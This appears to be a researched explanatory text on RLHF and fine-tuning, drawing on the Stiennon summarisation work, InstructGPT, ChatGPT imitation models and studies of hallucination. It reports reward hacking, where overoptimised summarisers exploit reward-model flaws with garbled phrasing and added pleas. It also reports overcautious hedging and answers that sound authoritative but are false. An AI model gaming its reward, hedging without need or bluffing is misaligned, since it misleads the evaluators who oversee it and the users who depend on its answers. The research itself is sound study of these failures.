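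Evaluators also had to read each summary before they saw the post and write down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story, since it is easy to read the right meaning into a vague sentence. They then read the post, compared two summaries and recorded their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

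The final data set contained 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, evaluators agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs. For the training data as a whole, Stiennon and colleagues reported that evaluators and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because there were two options instead of four, so random choices would agree half the time.

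The harm done by disagreement between evaluators depends on its cause. Suppose each pair has a better summary, and each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The evaluators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.83. Under these assumptions, the majority vote of three evaluators should pick the better summary about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this, the majority agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single evaluator.

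Much of the disagreement therefore behaved like random error, which a reward model can average out over thousands of comparisons. But if most evaluators share a preference, such as for longer summaries, more data only makes the reward model reproduce that preference more precisely.

The better-trained evaluators also help to test the suspicion from 2019. They still preferred the opening sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and they had good reasons. Stiennon and colleagues went through a sample of 143 such judgements and found 20 in which the evaluator had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more out of seven. In those 20 cases, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point, often because the editors had written them for readers who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

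On Reddit, however, the new evaluators gave poor marks to summaries made of a post's opening sentences. The 2019 evaluators had preferred such summaries to the posters' own 97% of the time. Part of the change may be due to the two projects selecting their posts differently, but the suspicion of a shortcut still seems much stronger for Reddit than for news.

### Better than the demonstrations

The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF beat the posters' own summaries in about 70% of comparisons, and the 1.3-billion-parameter one beat them in 61%. A model trained only with SFT beat them in 43%, though it was ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model.

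A model that perfectly reproduced the full range of the posters' summaries would win about half its comparisons with them, because evaluators could not tell the two apart. Training a model to imitate the posters aims for that level, and making the model bigger only brings it closer. RLHF is not limited to that level, because evaluators can reward a summary that is better than the poster's whenever the model happens to write one.

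So the posters' summaries did not limit what the model could learn, and the preference for its output is evidence that feedback can improve on demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the model summarised better than people can, because posters write a TL;DR quickly, for readers who have the whole post above it. OpenAI acknowledges that the human summaries were not of the highest possible quality and that the models had probably not reached human-level performance. OpenAI also did not train a model on demonstrations made as carefully as the comparisons, because these would have cost too much, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from comparing summaries and how much from spending thousands of hours on good data.

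Length accounts for some of this preference. Evaluators tended to prefer longer summaries, so training pushed the models to write close to the maximum length allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger model's success rate fell from 70% to 65%, and the difference in length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. A longer summary can include more of the post, so the gain from length is partly a real improvement, though an easy one to make.

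The new model did not go back to copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's pairs of neighbouring words that followed the source, and found 46% for the large RLHF model and 49% for the SFT model. The trained evaluators may explain this, but the models were also several times larger, the summaries were shorter, and reinforcement learning now began from a model that had learned to write summaries. In 2019, starting from an SFT model had already cut the copying of whole sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%.

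The model also did well on news articles, which it had never been trained to summarise. Evaluators gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, and gave 5.54 to human-written ones nearly twice as long. A model that had only learned to please people with the style of a Reddit post would probably have done worse.

### Accuracy and coverage

A preference between two summaries does not show what the evaluator liked, so Stiennon and colleagues also asked evaluators to score summaries separately, from 1 to 7, on several qualities. Accuracy meant that the summary's statements matched the post, and coverage meant that the summary included the post's important information. A summary could score at most 5 for accuracy if it contradicted the post or added anything the post did not mention. Evaluators also rated each summary's overall quality and how clear it was on its own.

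The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all of these, and the biggest improvement was in coverage. Of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 45% received a perfect overall score, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. Evaluators found that the RLHF models could still produce inaccurate summaries.

The separate scores are needed because a summary can easily be accurate while leaving almost everything out. In one post, a woman had forgotten to give her manager her schedule from a second job and was afraid of the consequences. When the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", was used as a summary, an evaluator gave it 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

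Evaluators had to weigh accuracy against coverage whenever they compared summaries. Stiennon and colleagues highlighted an especially hard case. A woman whose mother had left her at 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and was having trouble organising her bridesmaids. One summary mentioned both problems but added a doubt she had not expressed, about whether to try on dresses. The other was entirely accurate but reported only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four evaluators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

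Perhaps none of the four overlooked anything, since an evaluator can notice an error and still prefer the summary that contains it. The detection rate is therefore an upper limit on how often an error makes a response lose the comparison.

Evaluators can also miss the error even when they have the source. In one of the news articles, a plane's crew had a family removed after their 19-month-old girl cried. A base model wrote in its summary that the family was thrown off because "their son refused to wear a seatbelt". An evaluator gave the summary 6 for accuracy, although the instructions allowed no more than 5 for a summary with any contradiction. This is a single score, and the same evaluator gave the summary only 2 overall, but it shows that a trained person with the article at hand can score a plain mistake too leniently.

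The reward model learned many of these distinctions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the large reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When evaluators made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher almost as often as other people preferred it. When the improved version was shorter, people preferred it about three-quarters of the time, but the model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time, so it had exaggerated people's preference for longer summaries.

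### Training too hard on the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of this imperfect reward model. They trained a series of summarisers against it, varying only β, the strength of the drift penalty. A weaker penalty let the score climb higher. Evaluators then compared each summariser's output with the posters' own summaries. This gave the researchers one curve for how often the reward model predicted that people would prefer the summariser's version and another for how often they actually did.

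At first, predicted and real preference both rose. The best summaries came from models that scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written summaries. Beyond that point, predicted preference kept rising while real preference fell.

The most extreme model wrote almost every summary in the same bizarre pattern. When a 28-year-old man in San Jose asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the model wrote that he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In another summary, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a tenant's broken fridge. Most of the summaries also contained a complaint about something "negatively effecting" the writer's life and swearing about somebody's "policy" or behaviour, then ended with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough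 gist of the posts.

This model had drifted to a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter model. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 250 means that each token was, on a geometric average, about 180 times more probable under this model than under the SFT model. For a divergence of 18, the factor is about 1.5. The reward model had been trained on summaries by models that stayed fairly close to ordinary English, so its training had not covered words like "postponees".

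The pleas for help may have come from a more specific flaw. Many of the posts in the data set ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post includes the question. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final small reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time, so a model trained hard to raise its score would learn to add such questions.

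Human judgements are too expensive for mapping the whole curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to its choices. They then trained language models against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed a simple curve:

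gold score = d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and a score of zero is the level of the starting model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b. Between the two points, d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the KL divergence grows by a factor of e² (about 7.4). If the formula holds that far out, a model with about seven times the KL divergence of the best one scores no better than the starting model.

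Larger reward models and more comparisons both produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. In these experiments, the penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

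Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train directly on the comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. Quality followed the same kind of curve as in Gao's experiments. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Developers also cannot yet predict how far they can train on a given set of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much drift its training data could support.

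In Gao's experiments the gold model is right by definition, so the experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its judge, which more comparisons narrow. They don't measure the gap between the judge and the truth. If most evaluators overlook a certain kind of error, a reward model that perfectly matches their preferences won't penalize it either, and developers will see no turning point in those preferences to alert them to the problem.

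### Conclusions that grow in the summary

Summaries of scientific papers are prone to this kind of error. Suppose a study reports that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks, and the summary reads "The drug reduces pain". Every word has a basis in the study, but the claim now applies to all people and any length of time.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original texts. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of summaries.

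Newer models tended to write less faithful summaries than older ones, although one might expect more capable models to do better. Evaluators' preferences could explain this, because a short general statement is clearer and more useful than one hedged with sample sizes and time limits, and a hasty evaluator would not notice that the hedges were missing. But Peters and Chin-Yee compared finished models, not stages of training, so the fault could equally come from pre-training, from demonstrations, or from popular science writing in either. Their models also date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may differ for today's models.

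The trade-off between accuracy and coverage also appears in tests of newer models. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested how well models find facts in long documents and reason about them, a task close to summarising. Most models rarely made things up, and when told not to, most scored nearly perfectly for faithfulness. But ChatGPT-5-mini scored high exactly where it failed to extract or infer the answers, because it had declined to answer and so made no false statements. The Reddit title that scored 7 for accuracy and 3 for coverage was similarly faithful because it said so little.

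### What a reader can catch without the source

How far evaluators can protect a summary's eventual readers depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Someone who reads only the summary | Someone who also has the source |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or ambiguous wording | Notices it easily | May read the right meaning into it |
| Invented or altered detail | Notices it only if it is implausible | Can look it up |
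| Swapped names or roles | Rarely notices | Can look it up |
| Missing main point | Rarely notices | Notices after reading the whole source |
| Missing qualification | Rarely notices | Has to look for words that the summary leaves out |

The bizarre summaries from the overoptimisation experiment belong in the first row, and anyone could reject them. The SFT model's summary about the woman with two jobs belongs in the second. Her manager had given her no shifts that week because of her mistake, but the model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", which is fluent, plausible and false. An evaluator who had the post marked the summary down for accuracy, but a friend who saw only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

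Overgeneralisation is harder to catch than a false detail, even with the source at hand. An evaluator can check a detail by searching the text for it, but can only notice a missing qualification after reading the study closely enough to know what limits its authors set. That takes time and some training for a scientific paper, but little of either for a Reddit post of a few hundred words.

During training, developers give evaluators the source text. But most people ask for a summary because they have not read the original and don't intend to, so they depend on what those evaluators noticed and chose to penalise.

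## Following instructions: InstructGPT and the models that copied ChatGPT

A general assistant is harder to judge than a summariser, because most requests have no source text to check the response against. OpenAI extended its method to such requests with InstructGPT in early 2022, before it released ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Both groups taught their models with demonstrations, and people thought highly of the results. However, the Berkeley models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

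### Who taught InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from versions of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' responses and carried out the main evaluations.

Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged passages that were toxic, sexual, violent or political, ranked several responses to real prompts, and wrote their own responses to sensitive requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

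The test favoured people who noticed offensive content and ranked responses as the researchers did. No part of it specifically tested whether people could spot false statements, although ranking responses by quality must have involved some of that. The researchers generally told contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied |
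|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing, because the reward model did the scoring |

The contractors gave far more judgements than demonstrations, because ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. They wrote most of the prompts for the first stage themselves, and half of their demonstrations for these were no longer than 18 tokens. Most or all of the prompts for the later stages came from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, while about one in eight was a factual or other open question and only 4% asked for a summary.

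For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from people who had been told to favour a helpful response over a truthful one when they had to choose.

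### Preferred to a model a hundred times larger

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Evaluators preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

In many of its failures, GPT-3 didn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments, like one you might find on a web page for teachers.

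Better prompting closes some of this gap without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a prompt so that GPT-3 would treat the prompt as an instruction. With the best text they found, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%.

A second group of contractors, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the contractors who had helped train it. The amount of training data did not explain the preference either. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from two earlier instruction collections, FLAN and T0, and evaluators preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The earlier collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification, and customers seldom asked for such tasks.

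InstructGPT's scores on standard tests are a useful check on what the evaluators were responding to. In these tests the models saw no worked examples first:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible ending to a passage | 55% | 55% | 78% |
| SQuAD: answer questions about a passage (out of 100) | 52 | 45 | 64 |
| DROP: answer questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic (out of 100) | 18 | 15 | 28 |

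Fine-tuning didn't change the small model's score on the first test and lowered its scores on the other two. SQuAD and DROP measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a chattier style may explain part of the drop. But the model that evaluators preferred was clearly the less capable one, and it was more useful to the customers because it did what they asked.

### Fewer inventions, uneven truthfulness

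About a fifth of the customers' prompts for the reward model included a text that the response was supposed to stick to, such as a document to summarize or answer questions about. On such tasks, 41% of GPT-3's responses contained invented information, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. This is the clearest gain in correctness that Ouyang and colleagues report, and it came where evaluators could check a response against the source.

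For truth about the world at large, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They describe the improvement in truthful and informative answers as roughly a doubling in one place and as small but significant in another. Their automatic scores, which come from models trained to judge such answers, show how much depends on the prompt. These are the results for the largest models when the prompt contained only sample questions and answers:

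| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

Demonstrations nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from answers like "I have no comment", which are uninformative but count as true because they contain nothing false. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose substantially only after the comparisons and reinforcement learning. When the prompt also included an instruction to decline unless certain, that share was just 32% for InstructGPT, against 24% for GPT-3.

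The smallest InstructGPT did not improve on the truthfulness test. When people judged its answers, it did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, even though evaluators had preferred its answers to everyday requests over those of a model a hundred times larger.

Ouyang and colleagues also describe simple mistakes they noticed in the largest model. It struggled with instructions that combined several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that "some experts believe that the act of eating a sock helps the brain" to leave its altered state. GPT-3 had answered the same question with a riddle about enlightenment and smelly feet. Both answers are nonsense, but only InstructGPT's sounds like a factual explanation. The researchers suspected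 that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

InstructGPT also had the opposite fault of being too cautious. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed, it said nobody could predict this accurately and listed the relevant factors. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they thought the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general. An evaluator can spot hedging, a sign of humility, at a glance, but needs to know the subject to judge whether a question really is uncertain.

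### Small models that copied ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on its answers and announced that their models were nearly as good. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations of ChatGPT.

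The researchers used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main data set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They trained the models with SFT alone, without comparisons or a reward model.

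About 70 crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

The researchers were surprised at first by how good the copies seemed, so they turned to tests with known answers, covering factual questions, school and professional exam questions, and programming. The copies trained on broad conversations did no better than their base models on any of these tests, and did worse on some. In a second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test that asks for short facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate copies on those alone.

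| Base model | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After 6,000 short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The drop after training on broad conversations probably overstates any loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match and a copy of ChatGPT tends to answer in whole paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. But that mismatch does not explain why crowd workers rated the copies so close to ChatGPT.

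One example suggests how that happened. The researchers asked ChatGPT and the copy how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary that began "Overall". ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the copy's was wrong throughout but sounded just as authoritative. A crowd worker who had never studied reinforcement learning would have had no way to tell which answer was more accurate.

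Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the copies matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time, the copy trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself 83% of the time. The copies needed even less data to pick up an authoritative tone. GPT-4 found that tone in 57% of the base model's answers and in 99% after 20 million tokens of training, so more data could barely raise the figure.

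Both the ratings and the test scores rose as the researchers moved to larger base models, from 1.5 to 7 to 13 billion parameters, while adding more conversations improved neither by much. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better pre-training than from more imitation. They used size as a stand-in for the base model's quality, but LLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in its training text and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

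### Why style comes first

The SFT loss partly explains this result, because it weights every token equally and most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Suppose a demonstration has 50 tokens, of which two carry the facts and 48 depend on wording and layout. (The numbers are invented.) Before training, the model gives each of the 48 a probability of 0.4 and each of the two factual tokens a probability of 0.1. The wording tokens contribute 44.0 to the loss and the factual tokens contribute 4.6. Raising the probability of each wording token from 0.4 to 0.6 would lower the loss by 19.5, while learning both facts perfectly would lower it by only 4.6.

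Repetition widens the difference. If 10,000 demonstrations all open with an overview and end with a summary, each one pushes the model's parameters towards that layout. A given fact may occur in only one demonstration, and learning it doesn't help with the other 9,999. The layout also carries over to new questions, which people use to test the model. The base model was already trained on plenty of confident, well-organised prose, so fine-tuning only has to make that kind of writing more likely.

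Training on some answers can also make a model more competent at others, as when it learns a method for solving equations. But learning a method from finished answers is much harder than copying how they look.

Ouyang and colleagues found another sign that token loss and people's preferences measure different things. They trained their models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but evaluators preferred models that were trained for longer.

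Comparisons can correct the imbalance, because an evaluator who notices one false word can reject all 50 tokens for it. But if the Berkeley crowd workers had supplied training comparisons, many would have rewarded the wrong answer about actor-critic methods.

### Drawing out what the base model knows

Gudibande and colleagues adopt a view they take from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning is a light procedure that trains it to bring them out. They prefer this to the harsher view these findings suggest, that fine-tuning only teaches a model to sound like an expert. On Schulman's view, imitation disappointed because LLaMA had less knowledge than ChatGPT for fine-tuning to bring out. Training a model on facts it did not learn in pre-training may even teach it to guess.

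By this reply, fine-tuning improves correctness if the model gives more true answers by using facts it learned in pretraining, even if it learns no new ones. "Only style" is then a poor description of the change, since how a model answers includes whether it uses those facts.

Several details of the InstructGPT project fit this account. Adding text to the prompt closed part of the gap without any training. The largest model followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 already answered one such question about code properly about half the time. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train it, which is very little for teaching a model much about the world.

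The Berkeley experiment with 6,000 short questions is also consistent with this. Those questions could have contained only a few of the answers needed for the test, yet the larger copy's score rose from 20 to 27. Most of the gain probably came from learning to give the short, direct answers that score well on the test.

But someone could credit any improvement after fine-tuning to a hidden ability, so the reply needs to make a testable prediction. A natural one is that training on a few tasks should also bring out the ability on others.

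Two studies from 2026 bear on that prediction, although they concern humanlike behavior rather than factual knowledge. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) trained five open, instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on people's choices in three psychological tasks. In one task, a player repeatedly picks from four decks of cards that carry different risks. The researchers tracked patterns in the choices, such as how often a player returns to a deck after winning.

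One version of the training used the ordinary token loss on each human choice. The other added a penalty whenever the model's overall pattern of play differed from the human average. The researchers then had a classifier, a program trained to tell people from models, judge whole sessions of play. The table gives the share of sessions that it took for human:

| Where the researchers tested the model | Token loss only | With the added penalty |
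|---|---|---|
| Trained task, patterns that the penalty targeted | 42% | 66% |
| Trained task, other patterns | 34% | 39% |
| A different task | 17% | 20% |

The classifier labeled as human at most 20% of sessions by leading commercial models, which had received no such training. So training on one task made the models more humanlike at that task but gave them little or no advantage at another. Rewarding the patterns directly worked better than copying single choices, because small deviations in each choice can add up over a session. However, it mostly improved the patterns the researchers had chosen to reward.

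Broader training gave a different result. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 experiments, also became better at predicting people in experiments outside its training set. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations in those experiments. Fine-tuning can thus bring out a general ability when the training data is varied enough. InstructGPT's advantage over the models trained on FLAN and T0 is consistent with this, since a million examples helped less than a much smaller set that covered what customers asked for.

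### Do tuned models resemble people?

Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behave less like people than base models do, even though the demonstrations and judgements used in fine-tuning come from people. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't mainly reward resemblance to people.

The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw a string of letters such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if it was an English word and another if it was not. The researchers gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to each participant's next response. They scored this with the same negative logarithm used in pre-training, but counted only the participants' responses.

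The models came from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, that include both base and fine-tuned versions. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These differences are very consistent but slight, since psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

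The gaps also seem to be growing. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 in the versions that followed. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so the change came from what developers did to them after pretraining.

A fine-tuned model tends to put most of its probability on one answer, while people's answers vary, and this alone could have produced the gap. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often a model's most probable response matched the participant's, and the fine-tuned models did worse on that measure too. The transcript format may still have favoured the base models, which were trained to continue documents, but presenting the transcripts in the chat format that fine-tuned models normally use made those models' predictions worse.

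These results count against the idea that fine-tuning simply rewards acting like a human. They are much weaker evidence about correctness, because a very accurate model and a very inaccurate one can predict people's answers about equally badly. Suppose 60% of people solve a puzzle. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.6 predicts them best, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that is right 95% of the time has a loss of 1.23, almost the same as the 1.24 for a model that is right only 14% of the time.

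Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in experiments on language and reasoning. They suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, that base models pick these up from text, and that training for correct reasoning then removes them. That would make the models' answers more correct. But they also describe human feedback as designed to maximise users' engagement, which would also pull models away from ordinary human behaviour. Either cause would lower the scores, and telling them apart would require checking the models' answers against the right ones.

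It also matters which people a model is supposed to resemble. Evaluators who compare responses look for the kind of answer an able and careful person would write. The participants in Psych-201 were ordinary people who got tired, guessed and made mistakes. A model could therefore come to write more like an able and careful person while behaving less like those participants.

In a larger comparison, Rmus and colleagues looked at success and behaviour separately. They gave 30 short tests of abilities such as memory, planning and perception to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs for each agent. On 13 of the tests, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly.

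For these 13 tasks, they trained classifiers to tell people from agents, using either their scores or their behaviour during the task. Classifiers that used only scores had a 0.55 probability of ranking a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability rose to 0.88 for classifiers that used behaviour. For example, in picture puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots, people and agents selected the right squares about equally often but clicked on them in different orders.

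So an agent can do a task as well as people do while using a different method. An evaluator who sees only the result would reward both equally, and training on those rewards would do nothing to make the agent's method more human. The study doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning, because Rmus and colleagues tested no base models on these tasks. Their agents also worked from still screenshots, which may have changed how they behaved. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in telling people and machines apart.

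## Factual questions: answering without knowing

An accurate demonstration can still train a model to make things up. Suppose a historian writes a demonstration that correctly names the mayor of a small Polish town in 1931. If the model learned that name in pre-training, the demonstration trains it to recall what it has learned. Otherwise, it trains the model to produce a name when it has none to recall. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

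### What a true demonstration can teach

Schulman (2023) argued in an April talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that imitation alone cannot stop models from inventing facts. Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. It applies to questions a model must answer from memory, but not to summaries, where the source supplies the facts, or to stories, where invention is welcome.

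A model trained on an answer it hasn't already learned, such as a mayor's name, may memorise only that answer, which does no harm but doesn't help it answer other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to answer questions of this kind with a likely-sounding name. Developers use demonstrations because they want the model to generalise, so the harmful effect comes from the training working as intended.

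Choosing the questions carefully is difficult because developers have no list of the facts a model has learned. A demonstrator who writes "I don't know" can also train the model to withhold an answer it has learned. Goldberg expected models trained on ChatGPT's answers to invent some answers and withhold others they had learned, because ChatGPT had learned different facts. This mismatch may partly explain why the Berkeley copies wrote confident nonsense about actor-critic methods.

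Feedback on the model's own answers avoids the problem because the rewards depend on what the model knows, even though nobody has listed what that is. A name the model invents is usually wrong and gets a lower reward than a name it remembers, which is usually right.

Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose these rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and four attempts at the mayor question give three different wrong names and one "I don't know". The average reward is then −0.75. Only "I don't know" scores above the average, so training makes it more likely and the invented names less likely.

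But reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model always names somebody. Goldberg proposed training the model first on some demonstrations of declining to answer, then switching to reinforcement learning. The model might then decline too often, and he considered the right balance an open question. The method also needs a scorer who can tell a real mayor from an invented one, which evaluators short of time may fail to do. Goldberg suggested comparing each answer with the demonstrator's, using a second model trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

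One reader of his post objected that in the InstructGPT experiments, models invented fewer facts after training on demonstrations alone than after RLHF. That result came from tasks where the model was given a text to work from, and the argument does not cover such tasks. Another reader asked why training a model on a fact it doesn't know wouldn't teach it that fact, as pre-training does.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

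In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random from its distribution. That gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts:

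| Category | When the model gave the correct answer | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, as its most probable answer | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, as its most probable answer | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only among the random draws | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

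The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done almost no harm by then, since removing them from the training set barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every answer in its training set, and its test accuracy had fallen more for sets with larger shares of unknown facts.

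A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts whose answers the model has learned to give, and U is the same share for unknown facts. For a set that is half known and half unknown facts, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% if the model learns only the known answers, and 36.4% if it learns all the answers. The measured accuracy for that set also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

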